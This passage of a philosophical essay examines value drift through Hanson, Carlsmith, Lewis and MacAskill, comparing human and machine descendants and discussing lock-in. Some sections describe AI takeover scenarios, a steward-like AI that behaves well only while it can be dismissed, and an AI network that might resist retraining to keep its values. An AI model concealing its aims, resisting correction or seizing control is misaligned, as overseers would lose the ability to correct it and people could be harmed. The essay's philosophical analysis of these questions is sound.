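Other accounts explain the liberal trend through human psychology. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think people evolved to adjust their moral outlook to their circumstances. Among our distant ancestors, strangers might bring disease or compete for food, but they might also offer trade or marriage. In their view, people in harsh conditions see outsiders as threats and care mainly about their own group, and they become more inclusive when life gets safer and richer.

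In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) agrees that frightened people don't become liberal, but objects that this can't be the full explanation. He argues that men oppressed women because women had less power and men could ignore what women wanted, not because men saw them as a dangerous group of outsiders.

Cofnas thinks the main causes are self-interest and empathy. Most people dislike being pushed around. According to the anthropologists he relies on, early human bands had tyrannical leaders until their members overthrew them and made rules to stop anyone else from dominating. Farming brought back hierarchies, and armies made them much harder to overthrow. Since then, mistreated people have pushed for better treatment whenever they could. As societies become less violent, their members get less used to cruelty and feel more for its victims.

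Cofnas thinks that neither self-interest nor empathy detects moral truth. He claims to have shown only that the trend isn't good evidence that moral truth exists, not that it doesn't exist. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* makes a similar point about agreement in general. People can come to agree through causes other than reasoning, so anyone who treats their agreement as a sign of truth has to show separately that they agreed for the right reasons.

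Someone who measures drift against a particular set of values can still learn from Cofnas's account. If people change a society's rules by pushing for their own interests, the changes will probably benefit those who can push. A founder who wanted every villager to have a fair hearing could take encouragement from the fact that the farmhands organised and demanded one. He should be less confident about those who can't organise, such as infants, animals or people not yet born. The process doesn't rule out improvements for them, and Buchanan and Powell point out that concern for animals has grown although animals can't protest. But self-interest can't have produced that concern the way it produced the farmhands' demands.

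Reasoning may have played a larger part in some changes than in others. Hopster lists it among several causes, along with shared technology, lessons from history and the need for distant societies to cooperate. The reasoning he has in mind starts from something people already accept. For example, villagers who think they should respect the interests of everyone in the valley may notice that they can't name any relevant difference between a neighbour and a stranger, and conclude that they should respect strangers' interests too. Huemer argues that seeing the lack of a difference is itself a moral insight, which logic alone can't supply. Whether or not he is right, this kind of change is the least likely to be drift from the values the founders would hold on reflection, because it begins with their own principle.

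According to Hopster, Philip Kitcher thinks that moral guidance first helped our ancestors respond to one another's needs and cooperate, and later led to an ethical discussion that could go in any number of directions. If so, the fact that people discussed a value at length would show that it had survived objections, but two communities could discuss their values equally carefully and end up with very different ones.

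### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

In 2010, Hanson expected uncontrolled competition to give our descendants strange values, and he found this acceptable. More recently, he has worried that competition between cultures is too weak. He calls the result "cultural drift", meaning that a culture's norms move away from what is adaptive, or what helps the culture and its members' descendants survive. This is different from value drift in the sense discussed here.

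In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares a culture to a car. A driver can stay on the road only if the car isn't too fast, the road isn't too winding and the steering responds quickly enough. Cultural evolution likewise needs enough variety and selection to keep up with the rate of change. Hanson thinks variety has fallen, selection has weakened and change has sped up.

| | Three hundred years ago | Today |
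|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | A single elite culture that dominates the world |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures that went wrong, and neighbours replaced them | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates are the main pressure left |
| Change | Population doubled roughly every thousand years, and peasants resisted new customs | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and activists push for new norms |

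Hanson thinks technology and business practices are still evolving well, because a firm can try a new machine on its own and its rivals will copy it if it works. He worries about norms that people can't easily change alone, such as when to marry or how to bring up children. These can change at random, or return to habits that harsher times had suppressed. He says that more leisure and travel, and less religion, work and war, may be a return to the ways of our foraging ancestors.

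Hanson's clearest case is falling birth rates. If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling about every twenty years, would then take over within a few centuries. Fifteen doublings in three hundred years would turn a group of 300,000 into nearly ten billion. Hanson calls this a straightforward projection of current trends, but few populations have kept up such growth for so long.

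The theory uses the past as evidence in the same way the founder did. When neighbours quickly replaced any village whose customs failed, a custom that had lasted for centuries was probably at least compatible with survival. If selection has since become weak, the worldwide spread of a new custom is much less useful as evidence of whether it helps anyone to survive. Neither how long a custom has lasted nor how far it has spread is much evidence of whether it is good by any other standard.

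Hanson's reason for judging by adaptiveness is that lineages with maladaptive behaviour disappear. If people want to achieve anything through their descendants, the descendants have to be there. This makes survival important by almost anyone's values, but it doesn't make survival the only standard. Suppose the founders' strict rule would produce a valley worth 55 to them, but one with only a one in five chance of lasting. A laxer rule would produce a valley worth 40 with a nine in ten chance, and a rule of joyless hoarding would produce one that is certain to last but worth 5. If failure is worth nothing, the expected values are

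0.2 × 55 = 11,
0.9 × 40 = 36,
1 × 5 = 5.

As Hanson's argument suggests, the founders have good reason to relax their rule somewhat, but the most adaptive of the three rules is the worst. They might not need descendants if a trust could keep bringing in monks from elsewhere.

### Objections to the theory

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a 2024 talk by Hanson, asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. Hanson had urged his audience to look at culture from the outside. From that viewpoint, the Amish replacing a culture that has too few children looks like ordinary selection. But the losses he warned about, such as a less liberal world and centuries with little innovation, are losses by the values of the present culture. The essay suggests that he could just say that illiberal groups are having more children and that this is bad.

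The objection is mostly right. Hanson's theory may explain why birth rates fell and why they will be hard to raise, which the shorter version wouldn't. But he has to use somebody's values to call the result bad. His list of possible remedies also shows this, since he says greatly reviving poverty, war and disease might help to restore selection, "but at obviously severe costs". Those are costs to people who care about something besides adaptiveness. In *Betrayed By Culture*, he considers whether anything like an objective standard could show that his own culture is worse than its neighbours, and says he now sees his culture as broken.

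*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a writer who interviewed Hanson, finds his reasoning circular. People want to protect parts of their culture from natural selection, but the wish to resist selection is what supposedly endangers the culture. There may be no contradiction. Monks who would starve without sheep can give up their rule against owning them in order to keep their prayers. They would be adapting in one respect so that they don't have to adapt in another. But Hanson's readers still have to decide which parts of their culture they would give up, and they can't use adaptiveness to decide.

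The same writer thinks the forecast about innovation is the weakest part. It relies on economic models in which fewer people have fewer new ideas, and Charles Jones, who built one of the main ones, says his results aren't a forecast. Universities and research institutes may also make innovation depend less on the number of people than it did when villagers improved their tools by accident. Hanson accepts that human-level AI could keep the economy growing if it were cheap enough, though he doubted it would come in time.

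Several of Hanson's readers objected to the word "drift". In biology it means random change without selection, whereas ideas compete hard for attention and can spread around the world in a week. These readers think selection on culture is as strong as ever, but that it favours ideas people readily repeat, whether or not those people have children. This seems a better description of some modern changes than Hanson's. It is no more comforting to a founder, because an idea's catchiness isn't evidence that it is good or bad by his values.

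### Does competition favour selfish people?

In the valley example, every household still loved prayer, but competition forced them all to work through the hours of worship. This suggests that selection favours people who care only about wealth. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has argued that selection need not favour such people among agents who plan far ahead.

Suppose two families have equal farms. One wants to be rich for its own sake, and the other wants the valley to be full of prayer in three hundred years. If the devout family is patient, it will see that land is useful for its purpose too. It will work during church services now, save as much as the greedy family does and pay for monasteries later. The two families behave alike while they are competing, so competition can't select between their ultimate aims. It might favour the devout family if the greedy one can't resist spending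 its money on carriages.

If so, growth and conquest would spread selfish and unselfish values about equally, as in the second row of the founder's table. The fact that a culture had outcompeted its neighbours would then be no reason to think its values were better or worse.

The argument works only if the devout family can wait, and some values can't be postponed. If the founders want each generation to pray, later monasteries can't make up for a century of missed services. The family also has to keep its purpose while living like its greedy neighbours. Its children will see their parents skip chapel every day for the sake of the farm, and may reasonably conclude that the farm is what matters. And if competition never lets up, the family never gets to build the monasteries. So the argument works best for people who care about the distant future, can pass on their aims reliably and have some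 prospect of a secure lead, and few human families have met all three conditions.

### Where did the old values come from?

The founder can also ask how his own values came about. If an invading army forced his ancestors to convert, his devotion needn't be less valuable, but the conquest still matters as evidence. If armies spread true and false religions equally well, he needs some other reason to think his own is true.

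Evolutionary debunking arguments extend this doubt to nearly all moral beliefs. Their premise is that natural selection gave people certain moral attitudes because those attitudes helped their ancestors leave more offspring, and that it would have done so whether or not the attitudes were correct. For example, parents who felt strongly obliged to look after their own children left more descendants than parents who didn't. If that fully explains the feeling, having it is no evidence that the obligation is real.

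This matters most to someone who measures drift against moral truth. They may treat a departure from present values as a sign that things are going wrong, and the debunking argument removes their reason for doing so. It doesn't follow that the new values are any better, because whatever caused them may be just as insensitive to moral truth.

Huemer thinks the argument undermines old values more than new ones. Evolution or tribal loyalty seems likely to produce a belief that one's own tribe matters most, whereas a belief in the equality of all people goes against both. Cofnas replies that modern concern for others comes largely from empathy, which natural selection also explains. If he is right, tracing the causes of people's values may give no reason to think that either the old or the new ones are closer to the truth.

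The argument is weaker if the standard is the values the founder would hold on reflection, since these don't have to match anything outside him. His love for his children is no less his because evolution gave it to him. But learning where a value came from may still change what he thinks of it. He might drop the ban on interest at once if he discovered that it began with an ancestor who wanted to avoid paying a debt, though he would almost certainly go on loving his children after learning that evolution made him love them.

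### Would the Greeks be glad?

Hanson often defends leaving future values alone by arguing that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix the values of everyone who came after them, and that our descendants may feel the same about us. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad that nobody replaced them with people who hold other values. If we carelessly created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be glad that we hadn't interfered.

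Carlsmith asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make our values more Greek. One traditional answer is that they would. If someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree. Preventing its abolition would then have been a mistake by his own standards.

The way values changed is relevant to whether they improved, but doesn't settle it. If argument led people from Aristotle's view to ours, the same arguments might have persuaded him. If wealth caused most of the change, as Hanson believes, there is less reason to expect that Aristotle would have agreed, though he might have. A change can begin for bad reasons and still lead to values that its opponents would have accepted after thinking them over, as with the drugged founder who would have come to approve of lending anyway.

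Hanson's position becomes uncomfortable if the way values changed can't show whether they improved. He doesn't think reflection explains much of how values have changed, and he expects the next changes to be as large. Carlsmith says that if the Greeks would be horrified by our values even after full reflection, and we try as little as they did to influence the future, we should expect to be similarly horrified by our descendants' values. Someone who cares about what the future contains would then have a reason to want more influence over it. Carlsmith is uneasy about that conclusion and thinks people should take the unease seriously. He also suspects Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be.

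The founder can try the test on his own family. He is glad that his parents failed to keep him in their easygoing church, but anyone who came to reject that church would be glad too. He would learn more by finding out what his parents would have thought if they had spent a winter in the valley and listened properly to his reasons for leaving.

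## Should human and machine descendants be judged by the same standard?

Suppose the founder can foresee two possible futures for the valley. In one, his great-great-grandchildren trade all day and never pray. In the other, machines that the family built to keep its accounts have taken over the trading, and they never pray either. Many people who could accept the first future would do a great deal to prevent the second. Hanson thinks these people owe an explanation, because most of what they say against the machines is also true of the great-great-grandchildren.

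He makes the case in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The argument has four premises:

1. Human cultures are very plastic, so people can come to hold a wide range of values.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at a rate that roughly followed technological and economic change.
3. That rate will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.
4. It shouldn't matter much whether our descendants come from sex and parenting or from "metal and math".

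The first three premises imply that our descendants will soon have very different values even if nobody builds an AI. They will be "unaligned" in the AI safety sense, meaning that they won't reliably do what we would have wanted. If the fourth premise is also true, people who fear unaligned machines should fear unaligned grandchildren about as much. Hanson barely argues for the fourth premise, beyond asking whether the difference can matter so much.

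In a 2012 comment that makes an earlier version of the argument, Hanson explains why faster change would cause trouble between generations. If values change faster but lifespans stay the same, each person shares more of their life with younger people who are more powerful and disagree with them. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson gives rough doubling times for the economy from 20,000 years ago to today. If values change at the same pace as the economy, the number of doublings in sixty years of adult life roughly measures how much value change one person sees.

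| Period | Time for the economy to double | Doublings in sixty years |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 years ago | 250,000 years | 0.0002 |
| A few hundred years ago | 1,000 years | 0.06 |
| Today | 15 years | 4 |
| Fifty times faster than today | Under 4 months | 200 |

The second premise is the weakest. Even if values have changed with the economy, they may not have moved steadily further from where they began. Hanson himself thinks that rich societies are partly returning to the forager values that farming suppressed. If values mostly shift back and forth as life gets safer or harsher, faster growth might bring them to the end of their usual range sooner without taking them beyond it.

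### Accepting both or resisting both

According to the argument, people who judge value drift only by its outcome can't object to machine descendants just because engineers made them. If human drift and machine drift lead to equally bad futures, these people have to accept both or resist both.

Hanson accepts value drift in both human and machine descendants. He told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in Lantz's paraphrase, that he wouldn't mind very much if people failed to control AI in the long run, because the AIs would be his descendants, and people can be relaxed about grandchildren who spend an inheritance in unexpected ways. Mowshowitz answered that there is a wide range between being sad about what a grandchild did with the money and wishing the grandchild had never been born. When pressed on where he would draw the line, Hanson said he would regret building AI if he would have preferred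 humanity to live a while longer and then die out. He would be disappointed by a future of vast uniformity but interested in one with many complex, interacting parts. Carlsmith wonders whether variety adds much, for example whether a diverse ecosystem of office supplies would be much better than a universe of paperclips.

People who judge drift only by its outcome can still accept human drift and resist machine drift, if they expect the outcomes to differ. Suppose the founder gives the trading town a score of 40 and a ruined valley 0. He puts the chance of ruin at 10 per cent if his descendants stay in charge and 40 per cent if machines take over. The expected scores are then 36 and 24. He has applied the same standard to both, so to object, Hanson would have to dispute his percentages.

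The process view can give another reason to judge human and machine descendants differently, since raising a child and engineering a machine pass on values in different ways. But it doesn't always favour humans. The merchant's drugged beer changed human values, and a machine could in principle come to its values through years of reading and argument. So someone who holds this view would still need to know how the particular humans and machines got their values.

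### How different would machine values be?

Hanson reports that most people who responded to his post said human descendants would share far more of our values than AI would, but couldn't explain much about why. In her conversation with him, Grace suggested that this is because AI could have any values, while human values are limited by our being a particular kind of animal. Hanson answered that anthropologists have found that humans vary far more than she suggested.

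One reader of his 2012 comment thought he was underestimating the number of possible minds. Human generations disagree about which god to worship and whom they may kill, but these differences are small compared with wanting to turn the Earth into computing machinery. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who also debated Hanson, had a good answer to this kind of worry, which is that the range of possible minds matters less than the range people are likely to build.

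Hanson expects people to build machines rather like themselves, because customers will want AIs that act as if they shared human values. Adults already put similar pressure on children, who at first only act as if they share these values and later come to hold them. He thinks it is unfair to compare the strangest AIs of the far future with today's humans. The first AIs to do human work would resemble us, and their successors would diverge later, as our biological descendants would.

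Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that people will train AIs to fit into a human economy to the claim that the AIs' values will be similar to human ones. Suppose the villagers in the valley hire a steward who is honest and polite for twenty years. He may care about the villagers, or he may care about keeping his post. Both motives produce the same behaviour while the villagers can dismiss him, but they might produce very different behaviour once he controls the granary. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws and social pressure will restrain AIs that hold most of the hard power.

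Hanson could reply that people don't know their own motives either. He told Grace that we can't tell whether we want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. That is a good reason not to demand perfect knowledge of a machine's aims, but it doesn't make the steward's aims any more likely to be good. The comparison with children is also uncertain, because upbringing may work only on a brain that evolved to respond to it. Settling this dispute would require evidence about how particular machines generalise from their training, which neither Hanson's premises nor Carlsmith's doubts can provide.

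Even a large initial difference might not matter for ever. Suppose human values start at our own position and machine values start a distance a away, and both then take n random steps of size s. Their typical distances from our values are

human: √(ns²),
machine: √(a² + ns²).

If a is 10 and s is 1, the distances after 100 steps are 10 for humans and about 14 for machines. After 10,000 steps they are 100 and 100.5, so the machines' starting farther away makes almost no difference. Hanson's comparison is therefore strongest for the very distant future. But the formula assumes that nothing limits human drift. If human biology keeps people's values within some fixed distance of ours, as Grace suspects, the gap between humans and machines will eventually grow.

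Hanson's case is also stronger if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky claims, because human drift would then be about as disastrous as machine drift.

### Speed, killing and experience

Aaronson thought that the rate of change mattered most. In his view, people can accept a 1 per cent change in each generation, even if it eventually produces a very different world, but they would fear an abrupt takeover because they would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them. If each generation kept 99 per cent of the previous generation's values, about 37 per cent of the original values would remain after a hundred generations and less than 1 per cent after five hundred.

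On the outcome-only view, speed doesn't matter in itself, but it affects how many chances people have to notice a mistake and correct it. That is a reason to slow down any rapid change, including change in human culture. Hanson expects change to go no faster than people can adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who these people were, Hanson said they were whoever dominated the economy. If machines dominated it, change could still be too fast for the founder's family to adapt.

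A more serious difference is that AI may be more likely than human descendants to kill us. The AI scenario that frightened Hanson's readers most was "foom", in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. Hanson admits that one all-powerful AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. If human descendants displaced us gradually, we might hope to retire and live off our investments. But he warns against relying on that hope if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace. Hanson asks people who think AI is far more dangerous how sure they are that human descendants would be much less likely to kill their elders even then.

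Readers can answer this question with moderate confidence. One observed that people have rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Another, defending Hanson, doubted that AIs would act together against humans. The cleverest people could perhaps defeat everybody else if they joined forces, but they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. Similar divisions among AIs would make some takeover scenarios less likely, but they would be less reassuring if humans could be crushed in a conflict between AIs.

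Some people argue that we should worry less about AI now because values will certainly drift later anyway. A commenter compared this to telling a ten-year-old not to bother dodging a car because she will be a different person in twenty years. Her values probably will change, but she still has good reason to get out of the way. Hanson doesn't make this mistake, since he doubts that AI poses an immediate danger like the car.

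Another difference, Grace said, is whether the successors feel anything. A world where some process makes a number go up and nobody enjoys it seemed bad to her, even if the behaviour looked the same from outside. Hanson thought this would be easy to fix. If customers care whether their AIs have experiences, manufacturers will want their AIs to seem to have them, and the easiest way might be to make AIs that really do. Grace suspected that many people would prefer servants who felt nothing, although she was less sure about co-workers.

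Hanson's answer assumes that customers can tell the difference, but in the same conversation he says that nobody will ever find physical proof of consciousness. If he is right about that, manufacturers have a reason to provide convincing signs of experience but little reason to provide the experience itself. This concern is not prejudice against machines, since a founder who wants sincere prayer could accept machines that pray sincerely.

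### Is the rest just loyalty to our own kind?

Mowshowitz admitted to holding AIs to a higher standard than grandchildren and thought this was good. But he also said he would be very upset if his grandchildren turned out as different as he expects AIs to be, so in that respect he would apply the same standard to both.

Hanson regards any preference for humans that remains after allowing for likely differences in the outcome as a kind of partiality. He grants that everyone has to be partial to something, and asks which kinds of partiality help a creature's genes or ideas to spread. In his view, favouring one's family does, but favouring one's own generation over later ones, people who stay on Earth over people who leave it, or biological humans over machines does not. Machines can't inherit our genes, as Mowshowitz pointed out, but they could inherit our ideas, such as a preference for democracy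 over autocracy. Hanson expects a creature that is loyal to its whole lineage, including descendants unlike itself, to outcompete one that is loyal to its present form.

He may be right about who would win. But someone who cares about what the future contains needn't want whatever spreads best. Hanson's example of music poses a harder problem for this person. People might not mind losing a song if they still had hip hop, losing hip hop if they still had music, or even losing music if they had some other difficult and expressive art. Hanson sees no principle for where to stop. The founder has the same difficulty with prayer, meditation and mere quiet. It arises just as much for human successors as for machines, so it can't justify treating the two differently.

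### Following the argument towards control

Carlsmith grants Hanson's forecast for the sake of argument and draws the opposite conclusion. If human values would drift until the future was worthless to us, humans present much the same problem as badly designed machines, except that the machines might also kill us. Someone who cares about the future then has a reason to exert more control over both.

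This wouldn't require freezing today's opinions. The founder could let his descendants lift the ban on interest, since he would approve of that on reflection, and try to prevent only changes he would reject even on reflection. Still, he would be trying to decide what people not yet born will care about, which makes Carlsmith uncomfortable. His essay on the subject discusses a book that expresses this discomfort more strongly than Hanson does.

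In *The Abolition of Man* (1944), the literary scholar C. S. Lewis argues that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. In the long run, this includes "the power of earlier generations over later ones". Each generation shapes its successors and resists its predecessors, but Lewis imagines that one generation eventually learns to make its descendants whatever it pleases. Everyone born afterwards would be weaker, however wonderful their machines, because somebody else would already have decided how they will use them. A few hundred planners, whom Lewis calls "conditioners", would rule over billions of people who had no say.

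Lewis didn't object to parents and teachers shaping children, as they have always tried to do. He thought traditional teachers passed on a moral law that they also had to obey, as old birds teach young ones to fly. The conditioners would believe in no such law. They would treat values as natural phenomena to produce in others, as a poultry-keeper raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

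Carlsmith thinks Lewis is partly right. If there is a moral truth, a planner who has stopped looking for it could do terrible damage, and people who believe in it can more easily explain the difference between teaching and propaganda. But if there isn't one, Lewis's only advice is to fear that conclusion. His argument would make all parents tyrants, because a small child has no settled values to respect. A mother who teaches her son to share is helping to create his values. Believing in a moral truth also wouldn't entitle anyone to force it into other people's brains.

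### Creating someone and changing someone

Carlsmith's main reply to Lewis distinguishes two ways of influencing future values. Imagine a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You can divert it to another button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty. Doing so wouldn't alter anyone's mind, since Alice would never exist, and Bob would be glad that he does. Breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and rewiring her brain until she thinks like Bob would be very different, because you would be overriding someone's existing values.

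Most influence over distant generations is closer to the first case. Carlsmith draws on Parfit's observation that choices affecting the far future usually change who will exist. If the founders move to a different valley, their grandchildren marry different partners and have different children. The founders may have shaped those children's values, but they haven't taken any other values away from them.

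Lewis also assumes that Bob is less free because someone chose his values in advance. Carlsmith disagrees. On his view, freedom depends on what a person can do and how they decide, not on whether somebody foresaw the decision. If you create Bob knowing that he will use a certain machine to produce joy, he can still think as long as he likes, and he could produce paperclips if he wanted to. Nobody is threatening him, and his brain works as it would if chance had produced it.

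That seems right about Bob's freedom, but it doesn't show that creating him was acceptable. Without brainwashing anyone, a dictator could fill the future with copies of himself who are loyal to his regime and glad to be alive. Other people could still reasonably complain that he had taken over the whole future to suit his own tastes, even if those tastes were good. Carlsmith also lists duties that come with creating anyone, such as giving them the resources and rights they need.

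The distinction has uncomfortable results for AI. A developer who could write a mind with the right goals from the start would resemble the person who creates Bob. But if the developer makes an AI by repeatedly adjusting the same network, the network might develop its own values partway through and not want to lose them. If it could also be wronged, further training would resemble rewiring Alice. People who follow Hanson in treating machines as descendants would then have a reason to protect machines from their makers, as well as a reason to fear machines less.

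Carlsmith doesn't think this rules out every intervention. He imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children and can only be stopped with a dart containing a drug that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks it is permissible to fire the dart. It would be much harder to justify using it on a peaceful, law-abiding neighbour who stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden. Her values are just as strange as the Nazi's, but she isn't attacking anyone. By the same reasoning, developers might be justified in changing an AI to stop it from killing people, but not in making it share their taste in everything else.

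Some of Hanson's critics reply that there is no neutral way to build an AI. A reader of his 2012 comment argued that if choosing a friendly design over an unfriendly one amounts to brainwashing the machine or cruelly preventing the other from existing, so does choosing the unfriendly one. Leaving human values alone isn't neutral either, because chance, competition and other people will then shape them, and Carlsmith sees no reason why these should always have a better claim to do so.

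### If every generation tried it

The founders left their parents' easygoing church and are glad their parents had no power to control their values, so they can't easily claim that power over their own children. If every generation followed the rule "control your successors' values", only the first with the means to do so could fully succeed, and its only claim over the others would be that it came first.

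The same reasoning applies to rival groups living at the same time. MacAskill observes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that leaving the future open can seem reckless to each group. Liberals and fascists, for example, might each fear that the other will one day take over.

An invented example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the valley's worshippers and merchants each score the future at 100 if their own values prevail for ever, 10 if the other side's do and 60 if they leave the matter open. If they race for control with equal chances, each expects

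½ × 100 + ½ × 10 = 55,

which is worse than 60. Both would do better by not racing. But if one side expects the other to race, waiting gives it 10, so it will race too. And if one side's chance of winning is above about 56 per cent, it prefers the race whatever the other does. Hanson's worry about central control and Carlsmith's wish for a better future could both be reasonable here, because the attempt to avoid drift can leave both sides worse off than the drift would have.

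### Fixing values for good

No generation has yet been able to win that race permanently. If one did, the result would be called lock-in. *Here Are The Pathways*, by the founder of the group Formation Research, uses the term for when some feature of the world, usually a bad one, becomes stable for centuries or longer. Forethought prefers a definition from an earlier paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which says a feature is locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, a valley that was sure to alternate between piety and greed for ever could be locked in, even though its values would keep changing.

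MacAskill argues that past rulers couldn't permanently control the future because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values exactly, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably pursue their aims without them. Advanced AI could remove these limits. A dominant government might write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and give the AI control of the army and the police. The government would store copies of the AI in many places. Whenever it suspected that the working version had changed, it could load an original copy and ask what the constitution meant, much as if Americans could ask James Madison.

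Designing the population might prevent values from changing as effectively as enforcing a constitution. If rulers could choose the preferences of the people and machines they created, nobody would want to rebel, and the rulers would not need to spy on anyone. Even without a dictator, parents might design children who shared their moral views. MacAskill points out that moral progress may depend partly on new people growing up without too much pressure to agree with older generations. If so, designing children this way would end that progress. People might also alter themselves, and a zealot could make his faith immune to any evidence.

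A group wouldn't need all these powers at the start. It might stay in power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It could work even for an imperfect regime. If each stage lasted twice as long as the one before, and the regime had a 5 per cent chance of falling in each, it would have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty stages, or over ten million years.

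In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to an earlier book of MacAskill's, Hanson questions whether anything could keep values stable for so long. Cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values change. Software doesn't age as bodies do, but it decays and people keep rewriting it. Hanson is right that immortality isn't enough. The newer essay partly answers him, because its proposed regime checks itself against stored originals instead of just trusting them to last. That still requires people to give an AI exactly the aims they intend. If they can't, the AI might faithfully preserve the wrong aims.

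MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, in how good the long-run future will be. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement, and Hanson would surely put it lower.

For someone worried about drift, lock-in is a remedy only if it locks in the right values, and a permanent ban on interest wouldn't do that for the founder. Drift can also end in lock-in. Suppose machines do whatever people want but also influence what people want. One writer compares this to a car that steers by a weather vane mounted on its own bonnet. Each change in values might please the people who made it, but the series might still lead to values that none of their ancestors could accept. If those values then became permanent, the machines' perfect obedience would not have prevented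 the loss.

### Waiting until people can judge

A commenter on Hanson's conversation with Grace proposes a middle course between letting values drift and fixing them. The commenter agrees with Hanson that drift is a danger with or without AI, but hopes that philosophy and better tools for thinking will eventually let people judge particular directions of drift in detail. Until then, they would postpone large changes without locking in present values. They see little wrong with some drift, because people don't yet know what their values imply about very unfamiliar situations.

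The commenter's argument rests partly on how much time there is. A pause of a million years would use up only a thousandth of a billion-year future. The greater cost is the risk that the pause never ends. Using the valley's earlier scores, suppose people who waited could bring about a future worth 55 instead of 40, at the price of losing a thousandth of its value to delay. If r is the chance that the pause becomes permanent and leaves a future worth nothing, waiting is better when

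(1 − r) × 0.999 × 55 > 40,

or when r is below about 27 per cent. The answer depends heavily on how much people would learn. If waiting improved the future only from 40 to 41, r would have to be below about 2.3 per cent.

Hanson doubts they would learn much. He told Grace that if people in 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about computers before building any more, they probably wouldn't have learned much, because people learn about many things only by doing them. He also asks whether waiting is fair to descendants, who might prefer to choose for themselves what they become, as we do. His greatest fear is that people will find every new prospect disturbing, coordinate to stop each one, and turn humanity into a "quiet" civilisation that never leaves the solar system. He would prefer a future in which strange descendants fill a million galaxies.

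The comparison with computers is weaker for changes that people can't undo. People can throw away a badly designed computer, but a civilisation that has lost the ability to care about something may never notice that it ought to go back. Experiments would be safer if they were small and reversible, and a pause on large changes could leave room for them. Hanson thinks the first ship to another star would end any chance of controlling change across all of civilisation. Forethought adds that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely. These arguments give people who want to wait a reason to make up their minds before interstellar settlement begins.

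Someone would also have to enforce the wait. MacAskill's earlier book proposed a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which a safe and stable world would debate what to aim for. He recognised that this would mean locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. Hanson replied that any power able to stop nations from competing for centuries could easily become the permanent ruler that MacAskill feared. Carlsmith also wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes irrevocable choices, but he adds that the process has to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate. These conditions would make a pause safer but also harder to arrange, especially in a hurry.

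Leaving every decision until later also has a drawback. Some bargains are possible only while people are uncertain, as finm (2026) points out in the Forethought post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* A homeowner can insure a house against lightning before it strikes but not afterwards. Suppose the worshippers and the merchants are equally likely to end up with the whole valley, and each side values its share at the square root of its size. Without a deal, each side's expected value is ½. If they agree in advance to split the valley equally whoever wins, each is sure of √½, or about 0.71. Once the merchants have won, sharing would reduce the value they get by almost a third, and they would have no selfish reason to agree. The earlier deal is worth making only if something will hold the winner to it, and an arrangement strong enough to do that for centuries would itself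 be a small case of lock-in.
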